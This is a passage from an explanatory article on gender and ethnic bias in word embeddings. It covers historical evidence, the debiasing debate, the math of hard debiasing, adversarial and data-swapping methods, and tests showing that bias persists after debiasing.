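Garg's group also checked how strongly occupations were associated with one gender. In the Google News vectors, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women lay almost midway between the male and female words. The researchers also used a separate set of vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on Google Books and a collection of historical American English. But in every decade, occupations with as many women as men were closer to the male words.

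For ethnic groups, the researchers used common surnames instead of words such as "she" and "he". The census share of Hispanic workers accounted for 28% of the variation between occupations, while the share of Asian workers accounted for only 6.5%. The researchers could not include Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

The fit was also weak in Japanese. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a separate skip-gram embedding for each year of the twentieth century on phrases from books and magazines. Across 18 occupations, women's share in the census correlated with how strongly the occupation's name leaned female at 0.364, or 13% of the variation.

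That figure pools all the occupations and census years. It could come mostly from lasting differences between occupations, such as the difference between geisha and lawyer, the most female and most male words on the list. No occupation had more than nine census figures, and none showed a significant correlation on its own. The result is therefore poor evidence that a word's vector moved when women entered the occupation.

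### Changes over a century

The American data are better evidence of change. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average occupation's lean moved steadily from male towards neutral, while women's share of those occupations rose. A single formula for estimating women's share from lean explained 24% of the variation across all the decades, nearly as much as the 30% explained by a formula adjusted for each decade. A given lean therefore corresponded to roughly the same women's share in 1920 as in 1980, though the estimate was imprecise in both years.

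Garg and colleagues also compared the vectors with surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 that asked Princeton students which traits they thought typical of Chinese people. The students' answers accounted for 15% of the variation in how close the traits were to Chinese surnames in the vectors. Changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the changes in this closeness.

In the vectors for 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". Both lists are plausible records of how Americans wrote about Asian people, but neither is evidence of what Asian people were like. An embedding can accurately record how people wrote about a group even if every association in it is false.

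Sakai and colleagues looked for a similar change in Japan around 1945, after which the American-led occupation brought women the vote and legal equality. They tracked 85 words about the home, 551 about work and 35 about politics:

| Words | Change in female lean per year, 1900–1944 | Change per year, 1946–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.00008 (not significant) | +0.00005 (not significant) |
| Work | −0.00017 | +0.00016 |
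| Politics | −0.00027 | +0.00023 |

The total rise after the war (the yearly change multiplied by the number of years) is about as large as the total fall before it, roughly 0.01 for both work and politics. Words about work and politics stayed mostly on the male side, and words about home stayed the most female throughout.

The timing fits the reforms, but Sakai and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of new laws from that of women taking jobs or of a wider change in culture. The fall before 1945 may even come from a change in what publishers printed, since censorship silenced feminist writers and nationalist publications multiplied. Embeddings also reflect only the part of society that reached print, and men wrote an estimated 66% to 92% of the books, depending on the year.

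### Countries and languages

If embeddings record what people think, speakers of languages with stronger stereotypes in their text should hold stronger stereotypes themselves. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, using career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries. For each country's main language, they measured the same association in vectors trained on Wikipedia and, for 20 of the languages, on film and television subtitles.

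The two measures correlated at 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. These figures are imprecise because there were so few languages, and the 95% confidence interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The vectors did not significantly predict how strongly people said they associated men with careers. In the subtitles, a stronger association between men and careers went with a smaller share of women among science and engineering graduates (−0.55), but the Wikipedia vectors showed no reliable link (−0.19).

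In a second test, Lewis and Lupyan checked whether British or American participants showed the stronger association on each of 31 IATs, rather than comparing whole cultures. The difference between British and American text predicted the difference between the participants, with a correlation of about 0.3. They had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result more convincing despite its modest size.

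The vectors partly record vocabulary. In languages with more pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", occupation words had stronger gender associations in Wikipedia text, and speakers had stronger gender-career associations on the IAT (correlation 0.57). "Secretary", for example, has a stronger gender association in Italian, which has separate male and female forms, than in English. Lewis and Lupyan regard this as a hint that language influences people, because such forms change slowly, but they acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

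Gender associations in word vectors do not simply follow a country's legal equality. The 2023 paper *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used 82 Wikipedia collections and 75 web collections in different languages, and found stronger stereotypes in text from richer countries and from those with a more individualistic culture. Richer countries tend to have more equal institutions, so using these associations to measure women's rights would often rank countries in the wrong order.

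### Associations beyond the employment figures

Garg's group tested whether the Google News vectors reflect more than the facts about employment. They took crowd workers' 2016 ratings of how strongly people stereotype each occupation. They then used women's share of each occupation to predict how female its vector and its stereotype rating should be, and compared how far the actual vectors and ratings differed from those predictions.

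Occupations whose vectors were more female than the census predicted were usually also stereotyped as more female than it predicted, and the two sets of residuals had a correlation of 0.81. A preprint by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) reported a related analysis in which, after accounting for crowdsourced stereotype ratings, women's share of an occupation no longer significantly predicted how female its vector was.

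Some of this agreement could arise because the news text is older than the 2015 employment figures, and both the vectors and the crowd may reflect an earlier workforce. The calculation also assumes a linear relationship, and if the true relationship is curved, both sets of residuals would contain similar errors. Still, 0.81 is high, and it fits the earlier finding that skip-gram training strengthens the gender association of stereotyped words beyond what their word counts predict.

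Occupations are a difficult test because men and women hold different jobs. About half of all people are women, so a word such as "person" should be equally close to words for either sex. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. They used word vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web text.

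The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.017, but the effect size was 0.465, which is medium by the usual convention. The researchers found smaller effects in the same direction for 538 personality traits (0.286) and 252 verbs that describe what people do (0.264).

Word frequency is the obvious alternative explanation, because GloVe tends to place common words closer to whichever of two pronouns is more common. Bailey and colleagues found that the words for men were not significantly more frequent in their text than the words for women, but each list had fewer than 40 words, so this does not prove that the lists were equally common. The result held when they removed "he", "man" and other words that can refer to people in general. It also appeared in GloVe vectors and in vectors trained on medical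 text.

They also found an asymmetry. Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "sympathetic", than to traits considered typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both. The WEAT cannot detect this pattern, because it subtracts one difference from another. These invented similarities show why:

| | Men's words, "male" traits | Men's words, "female" traits | Women's words, "male" traits | Women's words, "female" traits |
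|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes stereotyped | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| Only women stereotyped | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.200 |

In both rows, the difference for "male" traits minus the difference for "female" traits is 0.03.

### Neutral vectors or neutral decisions

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the argument that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should correct society and leave the vectors alone. They replied that software should at least not make matters worse. In their hypothetical example, a university directory has 127 nearly identical pages for computer science students, and someone looks for a student using a search engine that relies on word vectors. Because computing terms lie closer to male names, the engine ranks John's page above Mary's, which makes women in the field harder to find.

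They accepted that a gender association might be useful in some applications. But given the risks, they advised programmers to "err on the side of neutrality" and use debiased vectors wherever possible.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word "prejudice" only for biases that do harm, and argue that only its consequences distinguish a prejudice from other regularities in language. An algorithm given only the vectors therefore cannot identify the prejudices. People also disagree about which associations are prejudices, and their views change. The researchers ask, for example, who should decide whether the stigma attached to mental illness needs correcting in an embedding.

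Their other objection is that "eliminating bias is eliminating information", a point that other critics also made in 2016. Stereotyped associations between occupations and gender would be harmful in software that evaluates job applicants, but a historian would need them to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

The researchers would rather leave the vectors intact and correct the decisions made with them. People can know a stereotype and still follow a rule against acting on it, and the researchers want software that can do the same. In Princeton University's account of the study, Arvind Narayanan recommends treating biases "as part of the language" and deciding explicitly which are acceptable.

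The objection about information is correct but limited. Neutralising an occupation word's vector removes the part of its gender association that reflects who does the job. The comparison with census data suggests that another part reflects only what people believe, so removing it would lose information about beliefs, which historians also want, but not about employment. James Zou, who worked on both the 2016 debiasing method and the study of American history, told Stanford News (2018) that researchers can use embeddings as "a historical lens" instead of removing the stereotypes. Both are possible, since a programmer can neutralise a copy of the vectors and leave the original for historians.

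Correcting decisions works only if someone knows about the stereotype and controls the decision, but many programmers download vectors as one small part of a larger system. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues admit that their approach has no straightforward algorithm and would need long-term research. Neutral vectors protect people even when the programmer has never thought about the problem, but only against biases that someone has already listed and removed.

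### An accurate average and one applicant

Accuracy and fairness are not opposites in Bolukbasi's example, although both sides in this dispute sometimes treat them that way. According to the labour statistics that Princeton University cites, 77% of American computer programmers are men. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, someone who knows only a person's sex should therefore consider a man 3.3 times as likely as a woman to be a programmer.

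However, Mary's and John's pages both identify them as computer science students. Once the searcher knows that, the average adds no information, so ranking John higher is an error even for somebody who cares only about accuracy. A static embedding cannot adjust for the information on each page, because "Mary" has the same vector on all of them.

The case is harder when the average does improve a prediction. Suppose an employer knows little about applicants, and sex predicts some relevant experience slightly better than chance. Using sex as a predictor would reduce the employer's errors overall, but a woman with the experience would get a lower score because many other women lack it. If the employer then hired fewer women, fewer would gain the experience, and the average would stay accurate partly because people had acted on it.

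A correlation with census data cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues similarly argue that people can decide how far fairness should override predictive accuracy in college admissions, but only for that purpose.

### Harm to whom

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) criticizes how researchers conduct this discussion. It surveys 146 papers about "bias" in language processing and finds that their reasons for the work were often vague or inconsistent. Calling something biased implies a judgement about right and wrong, but many of the papers did not explain that judgement. Their methods for measuring or reducing bias also matched the stated reasons poorly.

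The 2020 survey "Language (Technology) is Power" asks researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to start from the experience of the people affected. This makes a claim of harm specific enough to check, even if people disagree about what is fair.

Bolukbasi's 2016 paper meets the standard only in part. In its search example, the harm is a lower ranking, and the people harmed are women in computer science. But the paper tests debiasing by counting stereotyped analogies and checking scores on standard benchmarks, and neither test shows whether Mary's page would move up. To find out, researchers would have to put the vectors into a working search engine and compare where the two pages appear. The career and family result also falls short of the standard, because an effect size of 1.81 does not identify anyone who is worse off.

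## Removing gender from word vectors

A debiasing method removes only what its inventors define as bias. Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published in July 2016, defines bias as a word's position along the gender direction and corrects vectors after they have been trained. Later methods change the training process or the training text, and some define bias quite differently.

### Choosing the words that stay gendered

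Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction g, the first principal component of ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only this one direction, though their formulas also allow a gender subspace of several. In 2015, Schmidt had removed gender from every word. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "queen" and "brother" to keep their gender, so they needed a list of words to leave unchanged.

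They searched the dictionary WordNet for definitions that mention words such as "female", "brother" or "wife", then reviewed the hundreds of results by hand and treated doubtful cases as neutral. They excluded "mating", although its definition mentions a male and a female, and "vest", which WordNet defines as a man's undergarment. This left 218 gender-specific words out of the 26,377 in their vocabulary. The list includes "he", "queen" and "sperm", but also "deer", "viagra" and "feminism", and they admit that the choice is subjective.

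Google's full set has 3 million entries, so they trained a classifier on the hand-sorted words and let it sort the rest. This extended the list to 6,449 words. The classifier was right well over 99% of the time, but a program that called every word neutral would also have been right 99.2% of the time. The F-score is more informative, because it combines the share of flagged words that really are gendered with the share of gendered words that the classifier finds. It was 0.627 out of a possible 1. (The list that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words.)

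Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" on the extended list, while "godfather" was missing. They used the list to debias skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and checked which strongly gendered analogies remained. Only 16.5% of the appropriate ones did, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones that debiasing was meant to remove.

They replaced the list with a rule based on two directions, one computed from pairs such as man–woman and the other from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. The rule neutralises a word only if its component along the stereotyped direction is larger than its component along the other. It preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The comparison probably overstates the rule's benefit, since its stereotyped pairs and the test analogies seem to come from the same 2016 lists. Still, the projection was the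 same with the list and the rule, so the difference comes from the choice of words to exempt.

### Neutralising the rest

Every word that is not on the list loses its gender component, and the program then scales what remains back to length one:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

An invented embedding with three numbers per word shows the effect. The first number is gender, with female words positive:

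| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.3, 0.9, 0.316) | (0, 0.943, 0.331) |
| receptionist | (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) | (0, 0.838, 0.545) |
| surgeon | (−0.3, 0.9, −0.316) | (0, 0.943, −0.331) |

For "nurse", removing the first number leaves (0, 0.9, 0.316), which has length 0.954. Dividing by 0.954 gives the vector in the last column. The cosine similarities between the words change as follows:

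| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| nurse, surgeon | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| receptionist, surgeon | 0.47 | 0.61 |

"Surgeon" moves closer to the other two, but "nurse" is still nearer to "receptionist" than to "surgeon", because "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a positive third number. That number could stand for something harmless, but it could also come from words that tend to appear around women in the text, in which case part of the stereotype remains. Other researchers tested this possibility in 2019.

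### Equalising the pairs

Neutralising "nurse" does not make it equally similar to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words differ in more than gender. Suppose "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.4, 0.8, 0.447). The neutralised "nurse" then has a similarity of 0.75 to "grandmother" and 0.90 to "grandfather", so it has changed from being closer to "grandmother" to being closer to "grandfather".

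Equalising removes this difference. The program averages the two words, takes the gender component out of the average to get a vector ν, and rebuilds both words from it:

e′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The plus sign applies to the word further towards the female side. Here ν is (0, 0.8, 0.224), and the new vectors are (0.557, 0.8, 0.224) for "grandmother" and (−0.557, 0.8, 0.224) for "grandfather". They now differ only in the sign of the gender component.

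| Stage | nurse, grandmother | nurse, grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| After neutralising | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| After equalising | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Every neutralised word is equally similar to both members of every equalised pair. The members of a pair differ only along the gender direction g, and a neutralised word has no component along g, so its dot product with their difference is zero. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2(w · e), so the distances are equal too. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues wrote out the missing steps of the proof in *It's All in the Name* (2019) because they found the original equations opaque.

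The plus and minus signs matter for pairs such as "male" and "female", which both lie on the female side of g in the Google News vectors. If the program had instead stretched each word's own gender component until the vector had length one, the two words would have had identical vectors.

The guarantee covers only 52 equalised pairs of gendered words, and it does not limit how close two neutral words can be to each other. Equalising also discards real differences in meaning. For example, "grandfather" can be used as a verb, and Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that this would matter to a program that predicts the next word.

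### Soft debiasing

For such uses they offered a milder method. Soft debiasing applies one linear transformation T to all the words, and chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W holds the vectors of all the words, and N holds those of the neutral words. The first term grows when the dot product of any two word vectors changes, and the second grows when neutral words keep a gender component. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the method has the same effect on the neutral words as neutralising.

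The group set λ to 0.2 and reported that soft debiasing removed less of the stereotyping. One reason may be that the first term sums over every pair of words in the vocabulary and the second only over single neutral words, so a λ of 0.2 gives the gender term little weight.

### The evidence from 2016

After hard debiasing, the group ran their pair generator again. Crowd workers considered 9 of the 150 best she–he pairs stereotyped (6%), down from 29 (19%). The number they considered appropriate stayed about the same. Given "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the debiased vectors returned "physician" instead of "nurse".

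The fall in stereotyped pairs confirms that the procedure worked as designed, but it is a poor test of whether "nurse" still has female associations of some other kind. The generator ranks pairs by how well their difference lines up with she − he. If "she" and "he" are equalised, that difference lies exactly along g, and any pair of neutralised words scores zero. Only pairs that include an exempt word can then score above zero, and all nine of the remaining stereotyped pairs include one, among them hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper.

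Bolukbasi and colleagues tested indirect bias, the closeness of two neutral words because of gender, even less thoroughly. They had no true amount of indirect bias to compare against, so they offered one example. They again ranked occupations along the line between "softball" and "football". "Receptionist" and "waitress" had been among the five nearest the softball end, and after debiasing "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced them. "Bookkeeper" stayed among the five, falling only from second to fourth.

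Debiasing barely changed scores on the standard benchmarks, but their analogy questions did not concern gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore used the 506 family questions from Google's set, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to what?" With word2vec vectors trained on newswire text, the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1%. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, the rate rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. They concluded that the method removes too much gender. Mistakes in the list of exempt words may be part of the cause, since a word such as "godfather" loses its gender if it is left off the list.

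Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, projected the gender direction out of every word vector, without a word list or an equalising step. This reduces 300 dimensions to 299, and by their measures it removed more bias than hard debiasing did. They also found that the direction can be estimated without gender pairs. Subtracting the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten common female names gave a direction whose cosine with the usual one was 0.809.

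Some researchers suspect that projecting gender out of the vectors for "king" and "queen" does no harm, because the vectors lose only the information that was meant to be removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this can stop the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman" from working. Who is right depends on the application, since a translation program needs to distinguish kings from queens but a program that ranks job applicants does not.

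### When projection equals training on unbiased text

Bolukbasi's group had no proof that projection does anything beyond moving words along g. Ethayarajh and colleagues supplied one, using the same definition of bias as in their criticism of the WEAT. A word w is unbiased with respect to a pair such as man–woman if its entries for the two words are equal in M, the table of co-occurrence values that the embedding reproduces:

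M(w, man) = M(w, woman)

If the vectors fit the table perfectly, each entry is the dot product of a word vector and a context vector. Writing m and f for the word vectors of "man" and "woman", and m̃ and f̃ for their context vectors, the difference between the two entries is

w · m̃ − w · f̃ = w · (m̃ − f̃) = λ w · (m − f)

The last step assumes that every context vector is λ times the word vector of the same word. (This λ is unrelated to the one in soft debiasing.) Projection makes w · (m − f) zero, so the two entries become equal. The new vectors therefore reproduce a table in which "man" and "woman" have equal entries for every projected word, as if the two words had been used in the same way in the text.

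The proof needs several conditions, and hard debiasing as published in 2016 does not meet them all.

- The vectors must fit the table without error. With a few hundred numbers per word they do not.
- Context vectors must be scaled copies of word vectors. This comes from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, who treat it as an idealisation. For skip-gram it would mean that every word occurs near itself at least k times as often as chance predicts, where k is the number of negative samples.
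- The vectors must keep their original lengths. Bolukbasi's group scaled them to length one first.
- The projection must remove the difference between the words of every listed pair. Ten pairs can span ten dimensions, and hard debiasing removes only the one that fits them best.

Even when all of this holds, the result covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to man–woman can still lean towards "policewoman" rather than "policeman", because the difference between those two words need not be the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". The entries of "nurse" for "receptionist" or "Amy" can also stay high. Ethayarajh and his co-authors suggest this may explain why later researchers could still group debiased words by gender.

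*Dual Debiasing* (2025) applies projection to language models to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender. It proves that if the stereotype and factual gender correlate with a vector along perpendicular directions, the smallest change to the vector that removes all correlation with the stereotype leaves the correlation with factual gender unchanged. Static embeddings seem unlikely to meet this condition, since the pair she–he sorted words by stereotype almost as well as by definition in the 2016 study.

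### Reserving one number for gender

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that any mistake the classifier makes carries over into hard-debiased vectors. They also thought that some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that hard debiasing deletes. Their version of GloVe keeps the information but confines it to one number per word, which a user can drop.

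Training minimises the sum of three terms, with weights of 0.8 on the second and third:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary objective. J_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition towards opposite ends of the reserved number. J_E is the sum, over all neutral words, of

(v · w)²

where w is the rest of the word's vector and v is the average male–female difference in that part of the space. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data. Bias here is still a component along a gender direction, as in hard debiasing, but the program penalises it throughout training instead of deleting it at the end. The researchers count it as an advantage that they need no separate classifier, though they do depend on WordNet to say which words are neutral.

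"Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings" measured the average component of occupation words along he − she in vectors trained on Wikipedia. It was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in the paper's gender-neutral version and 0.019 after hard debiasing, so by this measure the paper's method removes much less gender than hard debiasing does.

They argue that it is better at telling definitions from stereotypes. In a test of 440 questions, the program had to pick the pair most like he–she from four: one gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one stereotyped (doctor–nurse) and two unrelated to gender (such as cup–lid). These are the shares of each answer:

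| Vectors | By definition | Stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

However, training had already pushed apart 20 of the 22 definitional pairs in the test. On the 40 questions that used the other two pairs, gender-neutral GloVe was correct 75% of the time, ordinary GloVe 57.5% and the hard-debiased vectors 25%. Gender-neutral GloVe's lead over ordinary GloVe is encouraging for Zhao's group, but two pairs of words are weak evidence.

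### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, defined bias by how much a model's answers reveal about gender. They trained two models together. The predictor answers analogy questions, and the adversary uses each answer to estimate the gender component of the correct word. If the answers don't improve the adversary's estimates, the predictor satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its output is statistically independent of gender.

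The predictor is simple. For "a is to b as c is to what?" it computes v = b + c − a, as usual, and returns

ŷ = v − (u · v) u

where u is a vector that it learns. If u came out equal to g, this would be a projection. Let p be the gradient of the predictor's error, which is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and let q be the same for the adversary's error. Each training step changes u by

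Δu = −η [p − proj_q(p) − αq]

The first term makes the answers more accurate. The second removes any part of that change that would help or hinder the adversary. The third increases the adversary's error, and α controls how strongly it does so.

Adding the adversary raised the length of u from 0.82 to 0.96 and its dot product with the gender direction, g, from 0.08 to 0.55. The researchers call the resulting u highly correlated with gender, but it removes gender only partially. By their formula, a vector pointing exactly along g would keep 1 − 0.55², or 70%, of its gender component.

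The analogy "he is to she as doctor is to what?" illustrates the effect of removing gender from the vectors. Before the change, the best answers included "nanny", "maid" and "fiancée". Afterwards they were mostly medical, such as "obstetrician", "dentist" and "surgeon". "Nurse" came first both times. The researchers attribute this to "nurse" being the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these vectors.

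Demographic parity is an awkward goal for this task. The correct answer to "man is to woman as he is to what?" is "she", but an answer that revealed nothing about gender could not favour "she" over "he". The researchers were pleased that such analogies still worked, but this was probably because the removal was incomplete or because the search never returned a word from the question. They also warn that the training is "hard to get right and often touchy". The training produces a transformation to apply to the original vectors, which it leaves unchanged.

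### Swapping gendered words in the text

Another approach is to change the training text. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) made a second copy of the text in which every "he" became "she", every "actress" became "actor" and so on, and trained on both copies. They called this counterfactual data augmentation.

Their definition of bias comes from experiments on discrimination. They take two sentences that differ only in gender, such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she", and measure the average difference in the score that a program gives them:

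bias = average of [s(male sentence) − s(female sentence)]

The effect on an embedding is easiest to see in co-occurrence counts. In the invented counts that illustrated pointwise mutual information (PMI), "nurse" occurs 20 times near "she" and 10 times near "he", while the counts expected by chance are 10 and 20. In the swapped copy, all these counts are reversed. In the two copies together, "nurse" occurs 30 times near each pronoun. The pronouns are now equally common, so the count expected by chance is also 30 for each, and the PMI is zero for both.

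Swapping gendered words without regard to context can produce nonsense, such as "he gave birth", an example that Sun and colleagues mention. Lu's group used grammatical labels to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". They did not swap words that refer to a named person, so the "Queen" in "Queen Elizabeth" was left unchanged.

In a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, swapping gendered words in the training text reduced measured occupational bias by 66%, hard debiasing reduced it by 32%, and the two together reduced it by 83%. But swapping requires the original text and retraining, so someone who has only downloaded a file of vectors cannot use it.

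The exception for named people causes its own problem. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text that describes Tom and continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive." Because "he" refers to Tom, it stays "he" in the second copy, so both copies link men with executives.

They solved this by swapping names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each sex from American birth records and paired names that were about equally common and equally typical of one sex. Pairing James with a rare name such as Sybil would only have made "Sybil" a name that occurs in male contexts. They also stopped duplicating the text, because a doubled text has peculiar statistics, in which almost every word count is even. Instead, they made the swaps in each document with a probability of one half.

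They compared the methods on newswire text with three Word Embedding Association Tests. An effect size of zero means no difference between the sexes:

| Method | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Career and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Adding a swapped copy | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Swapping half the documents, with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| Hard debiasing with two directions | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
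| The same, with names equalised | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The career and family test uses first names, so swapping without names left its result unchanged. Hard debiasing generally did slightly better on these tests. On Wikipedia, adding a swapped copy barely changed the results, and the effect for mathematics fell only from 1.64 to 1.58. But swapping reduced the error rate on the 506 family questions, while hard debiasing had increased it.

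Dev and Phillips had less success with this approach. They randomly flipped words from 75 gender pairs in Wikipedia before training GloVe, but the differences between male and female words still shared a dominant direction, though a somewhat weaker one. When they flipped every such word, two strong directions appeared instead of one. They concluded that the text contains other signs of gender that a list of pairs doesn't cover. Their test was harsher than Hall Maudslay's because they flipped each word separately, so a person's gender could change within a sentence.

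Anyone who writes a list of pairs also decides what counts as gender. Lu's list pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "governor" with "matron". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that swapping "manager" for "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, although it has long been neutral. "Uterus" and "breastfeed" have no counterpart to swap with, and a list of male and female pairs leaves out people who are neither.

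## Tests of whether the bias was removed

Hard debiasing sets the gender component of "nurse" to zero, so measuring that component afterwards will give zero whatever else the vector contains. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, therefore ran tests that didn't use the gender direction. They took words that had leaned male or female before debiasing and could mostly tell the two groups apart using only the debiased vectors.

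### Recovering a word's former gender

Gonen and Goldberg tested two sets of vectors: the hard-debiased Google News vectors from Bolukbasi's group, and gender-neutral GloVe, in which Zhao and colleagues had tried to confine gender to one number in each word's vector. After removing words gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", they had 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for gender-neutral GloVe. They labelled each word male or female by its position along the he − she direction in the vectors without debiasing.

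One test used k-means clustering, which divides vectors into a chosen number of groups. The algorithm assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until no vector changes group. Gonen and Goldberg used it to divide the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups, without using the gender labels.

Another test trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, then used it to label the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between groups. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

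They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had formerly leaned male, and correlated this with the word's own former lean:

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
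| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Hard debiasing removed some of the bias. Among professions, a word's original gender bias accounted for 56% of the variation in its neighbours' gender bias before the procedure and 37% after it. With gender-neutral GloVe, the figure fell only from 67% to 63%.

Gonen and Goldberg also reran three Word Embedding Association Tests (WEATs). Hard debiasing makes neutral words equally similar to "he" and "she", so a test using those pronouns would detect little bias. They therefore used first names, and all six results were statistically significant. The weakest was for science and arts in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.0467).

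They published p-values but no effect sizes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, measured the effect sizes a year later, with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and with word2vec:

| Vectors | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe, gender number dropped | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
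| word2vec | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| word2vec, hard-debiased | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 |

Hard debiasing nearly eliminated the associations of male names with mathematics and science in GloVe, but in word2vec most of the association with mathematics remained. Male names also remained associated with careers in both. The association between male names and mathematics was stronger in gender-neutral GloVe than in ordinary GloVe, and was statistically significant only in the gender-neutral version.

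### Why the neighbours stay

In the invented vectors, "nurse" still has a cosine of 0.97 with "receptionist" after neutralising, but only 0.78 with "surgeon". This is because the other numbers in the vector for "nurse" are closer to those for "receptionist" than to those for "surgeon".

In an embedding with 300 numbers per word, the gender direction contributes so little to the similarity of most occupations that deleting it leaves most lists of nearest neighbours unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

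Bolukbasi's group knew about this problem and called it indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg object that the group never measured how widespread it was before and after debiasing.

Removing a few more directions of the same kind has limited benefit. Kresin and colleagues removed the principal components of their gender pairs one at a time, and no single removal changed the WEAT score much. When they removed several together, the vectors moved further from their original positions and words lost more of their former neighbours. No number of components was best by every measure.

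Newer models also spread gender over many dimensions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) found this in a Dutch version of BERT, a language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences.

### Whether the projection proof answers the finding

The projection proof that Ethayarajh's group published later in 2019 covers only a word's relation to the listed gender pairs, so it does not contradict Gonen and Goldberg. Clustering depends on how similar neutral words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" are to each other, which the proof does not limit. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing with a few pairs is not "erasing all vestiges of gender".

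Hard debiasing also removes only one of the directions that the proof requires, and removing all of them still leaves a good deal of gender in the vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the difference vectors of all ten 2016 pairs from GloVe vectors. A linear classifier, which can separate groups only with a flat boundary, still recovered the words' former gender 80.7% of the time.

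### Shared meaning or bias

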